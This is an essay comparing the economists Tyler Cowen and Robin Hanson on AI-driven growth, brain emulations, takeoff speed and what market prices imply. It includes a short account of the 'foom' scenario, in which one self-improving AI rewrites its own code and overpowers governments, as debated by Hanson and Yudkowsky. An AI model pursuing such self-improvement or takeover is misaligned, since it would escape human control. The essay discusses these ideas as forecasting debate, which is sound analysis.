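# Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson on AI Risk: Two George Mason Economists Compared

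## Two economists, two blogs and the questions they argue over

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson are economists at George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia. They are friends, and since 2007 they have disagreed in public, mostly on their blogs, about what technology will do to the economy and to humanity. Both doubt that an AI will suddenly slip out of control and kill everyone. They differ over how much faster the economy will grow, whether computer copies of human brains will come to dominate it, and how to regard minds that might one day replace ours.

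### The two men

Cowen directs the Mercatus Center, a research institute at the university, according to Templeton Ideas. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok founded the blog Marginal Revolution in 2003. He also hosts an interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler, which reached its 286th episode in 2026 with an interview of the economist Daron Acemoglu, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*.

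Cowen's best-known book, *The Great Stagnation* (2011), argued that American growth had slowed since the 1970s because the country had used up its easy gains. *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) made a moral case for growth. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen argued that society should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth and count the well-being of people in the distant future as fully as our own. Economists normally discount the future by several percent a year, which suits a firm's cash flow but gives absurd results over centuries. At 7 percent, a nickel today is worth as much as about $25 trillion in 500 years. Despite his concern for the long run, Cowen expected a rather modest future. He thought the most likely case was some 10 billion people on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years, with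 lives perhaps twice as good as ours.

Hanson came to economics late. According to his curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, he studied physics and the philosophy of science, then worked on machine learning at Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1984 to 1989 and on Bayesian statistics at NASA until 1993. He finished a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1998 and joined George Mason the next year. By then he had published "If Uploads Come First" (1994), an early version of the ideas in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

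His other long project is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for 30 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 30 percent chance. According to the biography on his university website, Hanson began this work in 1988, and helped build a market inside the software company Xanadu in 1990 and another for the Pentagon's research agency from 2001 to 2003. He would like governments to try "futarchy", in which voters choose the goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to reach them.

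Hanson's blog is Overcoming Bias. Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* describes it as a group blog in its early years, with Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as the main contributors. Hanson doesn't mind sounding odd. In *Fourteen Wild Ideas*, Hanson (2001) listed ideas that most people find obviously unlikely, including uploads, very fast growth and freezing the dead. He said five of the fourteen were true.

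### Em, takeoff, foom, existential risk

An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular scanned human brain that behaves as that person would. An em of a good tax lawyer would give the same advice as the lawyer, and a firm that wanted ten of them could copy the file ten times. In their older posts, both men call an em an "upload."

Takeoff can mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or the period in which AI transforms the economy. Hanson's forecast concerns the second. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition of about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years, growing just under 5 percent a year. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year.

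Foom is a very fast takeoff in which one AI system improves itself until it overpowers the rest of the world. For example, a program in a single laboratory might rewrite its own code over a weekend and be able to outwit every government by Monday. Hanson argued against foom in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008 and has not changed his mind since. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson puts the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world below 1 percent.

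An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. An engineered plague that might leave no survivors is a clear example.

### The exchanges since 2007

Before Cowen and Hanson argued with each other in print, they wrote a paper together about disagreement. "Are Disagreements Honest?" (2004) starts from a result in the theory of rational belief that honest truth-seekers who begin from the same assumptions should not knowingly go on disagreeing. People often do, and Cowen and Hanson concluded that much of this disagreement is not honest, because each side quietly assumes that it reasons better than the other.

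Three years later, in *Discover Your Inner Economist*, Cowen (2007) wrote several pages about his colleague Hanson. "Robin has strange ideas," he wrote. Hanson had paid to have his head frozen at death, wanted betting markets to guide policy, and thought most human behavior was signaling, which means spending money or effort to show others one's qualities. He also expected a "robot economy" that would grow more than 300 percent a year, more than quadrupling annually. Wages in that economy might fall below subsistence, leaving anyone without capital poor.

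In *Colorful Characters*, Hanson complained that Cowen was using him as novelists use a character, to voice opinions they would rather not state as their own. He corrected details, saying for instance that he gave revival after freezing at least a 5 percent chance, which is well short of believing in it. He did not dispute the robot economy, adding only that it would come "sometime in the next century". He was more bothered that Cowen had called the ideas strange without telling readers which ones were wrong, or why.

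In *Tyler on Robin on Tyler on Robin* (Marginal Revolution, 2007), Cowen answered that the whole book was an attempted rebuttal. He put Hanson in a line of reductionists running from Darwin to the early Carnap, and himself with Hayek, Quine and William James. Hanson found this too vague and asked for disagreements about facts.

In August 2007, Cowen listed his disagreements with Hanson in a Marginal Revolution post, *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* He put the chance of people becoming uploads, even within centuries, below 1 percent, and thought it would be easier to add intelligence to living bodies. He gave a person frozen at the time less than one chance in ten thousand of being alive in 2100. He also doubted that futarchy could ever work more than partially, because democracy also exists to hold a people together.

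Hanson replied the same day on Overcoming Bias. He had just come from a technical workshop on brain emulation, and doubted that anyone there would have given an estimate as low as 1 percent. He attributed the gap to barriers between academic fields, saying that in eight years he had never seen Cowen take much interest in a technical argument from hard science. The workshop is weaker evidence than he suggested, since people who think emulation is hopeless seldom attend workshops on it. Hanson also noted that Cowen's list did not mention the robot economy, and wondered whether he could take that as agreement.

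None of this harmed the friendship. That autumn Cowen (2007) recommended Overcoming Bias to the readers of *Foreign Policy* in *Expert Sitings*. Marginal Revolution's *In praise of Robin Hanson* (2009) describes how Hanson, while a candidate for a job in the department, emailed Cowen to explain what was wrong with his papers. They argued about ems again in 2016, when Hanson's book came out, and Hanson appeared on Cowen's podcast in 2018. They continued to dispute each other by name until at least April 2020, when Cowen posted "Why I Do Not Favor Variolation for Covid-19", according to *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*. Hanson was then promoting variolation, which meant deliberately infecting volunteers with small doses of the virus.

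### Ems and aliens on the podcast

Cowen recorded *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, in front of graduate students in February 2018. Much of it concerned *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson's new book with Kevin Simler about hidden motives, but Cowen also asked about the far future, including whether we see no aliens because they might all have uploaded themselves as ems (brain emulations) and gone quiet.

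Hanson said no, because ems make the empty sky harder to explain. They live in virtual reality, but the computers they run on need energy and materials, and an em economy would grow much faster than ours. Unless it destroyed itself, it would soon spread beyond the solar system and become visible from far away.

That led to what Hanson calls the Great Filter, whatever stops ordinary matter from developing into a civilization that others could see. The obstacle may lie behind us, for example in the origin of life, or it may lie ahead. Any discovery that the early steps were easy is bad news, because it moves the difficulty into our future. Hanson's best guess was that the first step was the hard one. But he told Cowen not to be complacent, because even someone who is 80 percent sure of that should see a 20 percent chance that part of the filter lies elsewhere, possibly ahead of us.

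Cowen then argued that Hanson's two books conflict. Hanson had just said that signaling accounts for over 90 percent of human behavior in rich societies. Cowen said that if ems will one day make up nearly the whole economy, then whatever makes people upload explains most of history. Hanson answered that the same is already true, since signaling explains what humans do with much of their wealth but not why they are so much more powerful than other animals.

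Hanson did not know whether he would regard his own upload as himself, and said that this should be an acceptable answer even after long thought. He believed he would, but might change his mind after chatting with it. The answer hardly mattered for his forecast, because some of the world's seven billion people would be willing to be uploaded, and a few are enough to start an em economy.

### One framework or many

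That last answer is typical of Hanson. He fixes an assumption, here that brain emulation becomes cheap, and applies ordinary economics to it until he has a detailed picture of a society. He sets aside questions he cannot settle, such as whether an upload is really you, if the conclusion does not depend on them. He also wants to understand the typical case before the exceptions. On Conversations with Tyler, he said he resented the attention social scientists give to differences between decades or countries when they have yet to understand the middle of the distribution.

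Cowen distrusts this approach. In an August 2007 list on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that Hanson likes theories with very few elements, gives those elements great force, and is fond of great transformations driven by whichever mechanism he has in mind. He accused Hanson of "seeking a false precision". Cowen thinks good social science is messy and needs several perspectives that do not reduce to one another.

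The charge has some merit. A forecast that depends on ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely, has only about a 35 percent chance of coming true, and a detailed portrait of an em society depends on many more than ten. Hanson can reply that he is describing what would follow if ems came, not predicting every detail. But Cowen was the bolder of the two in 2007 about the odds of revival after freezing. Hanson put them at 5 percent or more, while Cowen put them at less than one in ten thousand, "basically for the reasons that a stupid person would give". Cowen's distrust of any single vantage point should make it hard for him to be that sure.

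Cowen made the broader complaint in 2017, when the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about the "rationality community", a loose network of bloggers and readers who study cognitive bias and try to overcome it. Klein named Hanson as a member. Cowen said he enjoyed reading these people but would approve of them more if they called themselves the irrationality community. He saw them as another kind of religion, with its own culture, and objected to the idea that their viewpoint was the true, objective one. He added that some of them were guiltier of this than others, but did not say how far the criticism applied to Hanson.

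The writer Julia Galef, whom Klein had also named, answered that everyone assumes their own ethos is correct, and that rationalists at least ask for criticism and state their premises. Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, praised the community but thought it too ready to believe in science-fiction scenarios, including brain emulations. Hanson replied that calling a scenario weird only restates the claim that it is unlikely, without giving an argument for it. He had made a similar complaint about Cowen's book ten years earlier.

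Hanson was less loyal to the community than Klein's question implied. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that a group devoted to giving away a tenth of its income can check tax returns, but nobody can easily check whether a group is being rational, so its members tend to collect signs that they are smarter than other people. Near the end of the same conversation, Cowen pointed out that downward-sloping demand curves cover nearly all economic activity yet explain rather little of it. He asked whether signaling might be like that, one layer among many, and Hanson replied, "Sure, absolutely." The two are closer in principle than their posts suggest. In practice, they differ mainly in how far each will follow one line of reasoning before trying another.

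The habit has large consequences with AI because neither man can wait for the data. One question is how fast AI will change the economy. Hanson envisions an economy that doubles in months, while Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, fully accepted that very powerful AI is coming but still held that "the human bottlenecks are slow". Another question is what evidence should count when nobody has seen such a change before. Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to name investments that would pay off if they are right, as Yglesias (2026) reported in September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* A third is whether it would be a disaster if AI replaced us. Caplan, criticizing *The Age of Em* on Econlib, objected that Hanson writes as though ems were our descendants, while Caplan's own descendants are biological humans.

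## Growth history and economic models: how fast AI could change the economy

Hanson and Cowen expect much the same from AI over the next decade or two. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that AI will take decades to have a noticeable effect on growth or on the share of people in work. "GPT" here means a general purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, whose benefits come only after firms have reorganized around it. Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. They disagree about what comes later. Hanson sees jumps in the growth rate over the past two million years, while Cowen sees a rate that has hardly changed over the last four centuries.

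### Hanson's growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson used a history of world output that the economist Brad DeLong had built by joining modern output figures to older estimates of population. Hanson revised the prehistoric part and found that three eras of steady exponential growth fit the series reasonably well. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, about every 1,000 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry, which is growth of 4.7 percent a year.

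The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 67 times faster than the farming one. If the next era outpaces industry by a similar factor, the economy will double roughly every three weeks to three months, instead of every 15 years. The economy doubled about eight times during two million years of foraging and about ten times during ten thousand years of farming. Industry needs only 120 to 150 years for as many doublings, so if the industrial era follows the same pattern, a new era could begin at any time.

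Hanson's estimates of when the change will come and how fast the economy will then grow vary. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he thought the change might come within 50 years or so and bring a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects it within a century or so, with the economy taking under five years to shift to doubling every month or faster. Elsewhere he has allowed a few centuries, a transition of about a decade and a doubling time of a few months. Some of this variation depends on the doubling time he assumes for the industrial economy. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson suggests that industrial growth is still speeding up toward a doubling time of about six years. The same method gives a next doubling time of one to two weeks when it starts from six years instead of fifteen.

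Today a factory can make machines quickly, but a new worker takes twenty years to raise and educate. If machines could do nearly every job (Hanson expects those machines to be ems), factories could make workers as well as tools, and the economy could double about as fast as factories could build more factories. Bryan Caplan, criticizing *The Age of Em* on Econlib, denied that the economy could double every month. After a year of monthly doubling, output would be 4,096 times larger, and the mines, ports and power stations needed to produce it now take years to build. Hanson's scenario requires machines to build those in weeks too, and we can't tell from the growth rates of past eras whether they could.

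Those past eras also provide little evidence for a trend. Hanson has three transitions, counting the change from other primates to foragers, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he admits that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are poor. Most of the series uses a guess at population in place of output. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a contributor who had modeled this kind of history warned that if a model is just a curve plus an unexplained error, every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* supports the possibility of radical increases in growth, but adds that the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

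Hanson was careful about this in the paper. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his conclusion that a dramatic change could come within a century if one takes the series of eras seriously and if the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Both are large assumptions. A reader of Overcoming Bias complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, most people who had heard the forecast would be dead. That seems a fair criticism of the date. The eras are more useful as evidence that 2 percent growth is not a law of nature, since growth has changed speed by large factors before.

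### Why Hanson still rejects foom

Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles monthly, but he does not believe in foom, because he expects the whole economy to speed up together. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is unlike other products because a program that makes itself more intelligent gets better at making each further improvement. He argued that a small team with the right insight could therefore leave everyone else behind.

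Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools, and asking whether investors should believe its plan to outgrow the rest of the world. He then noted that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s. Engelbart's laboratory invented the computer mouse and much else in modern office computing, partly to make its own researchers more productive. The inventions were excellent, but the laboratory did not take over even the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that better screens and mice did not give the researchers better brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would increase its own ability to make further improvements.

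A disagreement about where progress comes from underlies this. Hanson thinks a capable mind is a large collection of separate skills and knowledge, which many people build up through small gains. A firm that is very good at one part has to buy or copy the rest, and its rivals can do the same, so he expects no single project to pull far ahead. The Industrial Revolution went roughly this way. Britain grew rich first, but its neighbors had steam engines and cotton mills within decades.

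Faster growth poses a problem for this argument. A six-month lead matters little in an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but if the economy doubles every month, a firm that is six months ahead and growing at the same rate is 64 times larger than its follower. Hanson's argument therefore requires copying to speed up too. He accepts that there is a small risk of damage from self-improving AI agents, and in Overcoming Bias he suggests extra legal liability for cases that come close to that scenario.

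### Cowen's case for a slow takeoff

Cowen expects the rest of the economy to hold AI back. He gave nine reasons and qualifications in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a Marginal Revolution post of February 3, 2025. He used "take-off" to mean AI's transformation of the economy.

Cowen started with cost disease, Baumol and Bowen's finding that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take a growing share of spending. A string quartet still needs four players, while a shirt takes a fraction of the labor it once did, so concerts have become more expensive relative to shirts. Suppose AI raises productivity by 10 percent a year in half the economy and does nothing for the other half. The whole economy grows 5 percent a year at first. But goods from the improving half get cheaper, and if that half shrinks to a quarter of spending, growth falls to 2.5 percent. Cowen thinks government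 and government-subsidized sectors will be among the slowest to adopt AI, and he told one AI enthusiast that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting would convince him of this.

Faster progress in one place also makes the slowest remaining step more important. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number reaching patients would still depend on how quickly the Food and Drug Administration approved them. Energy shortages, late adopters and workers who hate AI can limit progress in the same way. In a July 2025 remark reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen added human stupidity and slow institutions to the list.

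Cowen develops this argument furthest with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model describes work in which the worst performer determines the whole team's result. A basketball team with one bad defender will keep giving up open shots. Cowen expects humans to be the worst performers soon, at least in the work where AI is supposed to excel. He expects much of the extra intelligence in a new model to be wasted then, because its human colleagues will not be able to tell the difference.

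Cowen also argues that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, so adding intelligence should not raise output dramatically. This is his weakest point, because wages measure what one clever person adds to a team of ordinary people, not what millions of cheap AI copies would add if they worked mostly with each other. Cowen makes an exception for specialized calculations that need no human collaborator, and AI's effect on output depends heavily on how large that exception becomes.

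Cowen also draws on history. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to be quicker, but new technologies usually take longer than even sophisticated observers predict. North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet its growth has seldom strayed far from 2 percent a year, and he does not claim to know why. He distrusts the standard growth models here because AI is not simply more labor, more capital or higher productivity. He compares it to Star Trek technology landing in the backyard, and so calls his estimate of half a percentage point a year "very much a guess". He also sees no sign of rapid transformation in market prices. He takes roughly the average view of AI's abilities among people in the field, and his argument does not depend on doubting them.

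On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel challenged Cowen by saying that a farmer in 2000 BC, told that growth would one day reach 2 percent, could also have talked about bottlenecks. Cowen joked that he and the farmer would agree it was going to take a long time, shake hands and walk off into the sunset. Cowen concedes a lot here, because the farmer would have been right for more than three thousand years and then wrong. In Hanson's history, growth is smooth within each era, so we would see a long run of years near 2 percent whether or not a jump is coming.

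Another reply is that abundant intelligence can work on the bottlenecks themselves, for instance by designing quicker drug trials. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey makes a version of this point about a growth model in which new ideas raise productivity equally on every task. He argues that in practice there would be intense economic incentives to aim innovation at the tasks that slow down everything else. This argument works better for a shortage of engineers than for a Faculty Senate, because a lack of clever people isn't what makes a Faculty Senate slow. Charles Jones, an economist who studies long-run growth, holds a position close to Cowen's. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only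 modestly to total growth in the medium term.

### What half a percentage point amounts to

A rise in annual growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent shortens the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28. Cowen says that compounding would make the world very different in a few decades, which slightly overstates the effect. The economy would be about 16 percent larger after 30 years than without AI, and about 28 percent larger after 50. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits broadband internet with adding about a percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, about twice Cowen's estimate for AI. But that burst faded, as Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, whereas Cowen expects his half point to last.

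Most other forecasts fall between Cowen's and Hanson's. In Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, with Daron Acemoglu, who expects half a percent in total over a decade. Cowen is more optimistic than Acemoglu. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely. Anthropic has published growth scenarios of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, the lowest of which is almost exactly Cowen's forecast.

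| Forecast or era | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's farming era | 0.07% | 1,000 years |
| Hanson's industrial era | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Cowen, without AI | 2% | 35 years |
| Cowen, with AI | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Anthropic, "extreme" scenario | 15.4% | 5 years |
| Hanson's next era, slower case | 1,500% | 3 months |
| Hanson's next era, monthly doubling | 409,500% | 1 month |

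### The economy in 2026

Cowen has kept the same estimate even as AI has improved a great deal. In a January interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he again said AI would add half a percentage point to growth, with a full point possible. At the Sana AI Summit in New York on May 21, he presented AI as "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, according to the video description reprinted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen said in that talk that growth would rise only from 2 to 2.5 percent, because 40 to 50 percent of the US economy, including government, healthcare and higher education, would be very slow to adjust.

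Economists disagree about whether AI is already raising American productivity. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and thinks firms are beginning to benefit from their earlier investments, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Frey cites an annualized 1.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, and only 0.2 percent over the year on a measure that excludes gains from using workers and equipment more intensively. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve staff economists, finds that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Despite heavy investment in AI, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75 percent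 in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Cowen expected all this, and so did Hanson, since he said the effects would take decades. It is also not strong evidence for an increase in annual growth of half a percentage point in particular. If annual growth varies with a standard deviation of two points, it would take about 60 years of data to tell 2.5 percent from 2 percent at the usual confidence level. But growth of 10 percent would be obvious within a year or two, and it has not happened.

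### Faster AI research

The pace of AI research changed more sharply in 2026 than the pace of the economy. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

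AI may not have caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

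The evaluation group METR looked at Anthropic more directly. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

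The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same gains later. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

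Economists disagree about how soon faster research would raise growth. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they expect it to take a long time to raise output. Cowen could accept every figure from the laboratories without changing his forecast, because most of the bottlenecks he identifies are outside the laboratories.

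The laboratories' figures are more relevant to Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky. AI that speeds up AI research is the loop Yudkowsky described, and if METR is right, a weak form of it now exists. But OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024, according to nostalgebraist, and Anthropic has since caught up. A lead of a year or two looks more like Hanson's picture than like foom, though he had in mind many more firms than the handful of laboratories now competing.

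## Expert opinion and market prices: the 2016 dispute over brain emulations

Hanson expects the machines that speed up the economy to be brain emulations, or "ems", and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he described the society they would create. Cowen praised the book twice that year but said its scenario would not happen, because neuroscientists were not discussing it and market prices showed no sign of it. Cowen has since applied similar tests to the arguments of people who worry about AI.

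### How an em economy would work

Hanson's scenario requires models of brain cells, detailed brain scans and fast computers. As Economics Detective (2016) explains, each model would have to respond to inputs with the same changes in internal state and the same output signals as the living cell. A scan of a particular brain would show which cells connect to which, and a powerful enough computer could run the whole network. The emulation's makers would not need to know how a brain produces a thought, just as people can copy a program without being able to read its code.

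Suppose the computer, power and cooling for an em lawyer cost $2 an hour, and clients pay $100 an hour. Anyone who owns one copy can make a second and earn another $98 an hour, so people would keep making copies until fees fell to a little over $2. Human wages can't fall this way, because nobody can copy a human lawyer. Hanson therefore expects ems to earn roughly what it costs to run them, even if nearly all humans refuse to be scanned. He imagines most ems as copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, firms would copy whole teams that worked well together, and would use most ems at their peak, around a subjective age of 50. Em cities would be too hot for humans and would have no space to spare for them.

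Ordinary humans couldn't live on $2 an hour. But they would own most of the capital at the start, and Hanson expects them to live apart from the ems as comfortable retirees. If the economy doubled every month and a person's investments kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. People with no savings, insurance or generous relatives might starve. Even those with investments would be comfortable only if ems respected human property.

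### Cowen's two posts

In January 2016 Cowen recommended Hanson's forthcoming book in a Marginal Revolution post, *The Age of Em, by Robin Hanson* (2016). He called the book "Straussian commentary on the world we actually live in", after Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who looked for hidden meanings in old texts. On this reading, Hanson describes us, with a few details changed to make a moral point. Cowen also saw the book as a satire on social science and an attempt at a rational theology. He was "wildly enthusiastic" about it, but his reading let him admire the book without believing its forecast.

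A reader later asked Cowen whether he believed the "Age of Em" scenario would happen, and he answered "no!" in Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson’s “Age of Em” actually will happen?* He gave three reasons and called them all a kind of punting, because outsiders to a field should often defer to the people in it. First, the neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned that brain uploads might become the dominant form of civilization. Second, the people who did predict it claimed expertise in several fields around neuroscience but had not convinced the neuroscientists. He added that their common trait seemed to be an early love of science fiction. Third, he saw no trace of ems in market prices. Investors in 100-year bonds did not seem to take ems into account, and there was no bubble in energy companies or em-producing firms like the one in internet grocery delivery in 1999.

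The two men were closer than the word "no" implies. In the book, Hanson claimed only that his analysis would usefully inform at least 5 percent of future situations, or at least 30 percent if his key assumptions held. At 5 percent, Hanson would also have expected the scenario not to happen.

### What the neuroscientists think

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in "Tyler Says Never Ems". He was happy to accept the expertise of neuroscientists, but mainly on how hard it is to scan brain cells and model them on computers. He considered whether ems would then take over the economy a question for economists. He also thought Cowen had spent too much time around media pundits if he expected to hear a buzz about anything big that might happen in the next few centuries. In a second post, "Unauthorized Topics", he attributed the lack of buzz to academic manners, writing that serious people keep their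 opinions to themselves on "topics not yet authorized by the proper prestigious people".

Cowen quoted the neuroscientist Daniel Levitin's *Wall Street Journal* review to show how good the book was, but Levitin seems to have disagreed with him about ems. A commenter on Hanson's post, evidently Levitin, wrote that ems are a matter of "when, not if" and that most neuroscientists would probably agree. He objected only to the timing.

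Hanson complained in the Overcoming Bias post *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that nobody had surveyed neuroscientists about brain emulations (ems). Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues did so in *What are memories made of?* (2025), with 312 respondents. The median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that a working emulation could in theory be built from a preserved brain, and expected the first human emulation around 2125. These answers are hard to reconcile with Cowen's impression that neuroscientists were unconvinced by the idea, although a date a century away explains why his acquaintances never brought it up. The survey doesn't settle whether ems would dominate the economy.

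Hanson's principles made it hard for him to dismiss the argument from deference. According to Econlib, he has said that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think. His paper with Cowen on honest disagreement makes much the same point. But that point applies to people who have considered a question and reached a different answer, and Cowen's neuroscientists had mostly not considered this one.

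### Farrell's objections

In *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2016) agreed with Cowen's conclusion but focused more on whether anyone can forecast a society. He thought Hanson assumed that competition quickly pushes societies toward efficient arrangements. Farrell argued that firms in real markets come to resemble each other at least as much through politics and imitation as through competition. In his view, social scientists can identify the forces that limit what may happen but can't predict which outcome will occur, so he read the book as something close to good science fiction.

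In Overcoming Bias' *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson compared his work to predicting climate. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day decades from now, but a scientist can say how more carbon dioxide will change the average. He had described one point in a wide range of possible futures, and suspected that Farrell took him to be more confident than he was. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, agreed with Hanson here. He thought social scientists paid much too little attention to the future, and that the book showed what they could contribute even if many of its details were debatable.

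Farrell also asked whether ems would be free workers or slaves, and found Hanson inconsistent on this. He pointed to the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which owners reshape and break copied minds to build vast hierarchies of exploitation. Hanson answered that much of the book does not depend on the question. His wage forecast does not, since an owner and a competitive employer would both spend about $2 an hour on the em lawyer, but his picture of em society depends on it more. Neel Krishnaswami, commenting under Farrell's post, pointed out that economics normally takes people's wants as given. If an owner can edit an em until it wants only to work, a model of workers pursuing their own interests no longer describes the em. Hanson's scenario avoids this problem only if minds remain very hard to edit.

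### What a 100-year bond can show

Cowen's third reason is the market-price test, the argument that a forecast of radical change is doubtful if asset prices show no sign of it. He thought "backwards induction" would make today's prices reflect even a distant em economy. If ems were due in year 80 and would make a bond worthless, a buyer in year 79 would pay little for it. A buyer in year 78 would expect that and pay less too, and so on back to the present.

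The reasoning is sound, but discounting and uncertainty make the effect small. A 100-year bond that sells for $100 and pays $4 a year yields 4 percent. The payments after year 80, including the final return of the $100, account for only $4.34 of today's price. If investors came to see a 10 percent chance that ems would arrive in year 80 and wipe out every later payment, the bond should fall by 43 cents and its yield should rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. Those changes are too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

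The bond's price is more informative about nearer events, because about $31 of it comes from payments after year 30. Cowen's test is therefore some evidence against ems within a few decades, but almost none against ems in a century. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether prices had shown any sign of the internet 100 years before it arrived, and doubted that investors had noticed it even by 1993.

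Land prices would be a better test than bond prices. If rents grow 2 percent a year and investors discount them at 4 percent, about a fifth of the price of land comes from rents after year 80. Land can also gain from an em boom, whereas a bond's payments are fixed. But it is hard to know which land to look at, because Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities, and he has suggested Norway for the first of them.

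Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are more useful still. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so either belief should push rates up. In a standard model, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent a year raises the real rate by about eight percentage points, and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction adds about one point. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this argument to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and concluded that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either a boom or a catastrophe from AI within 30 years.

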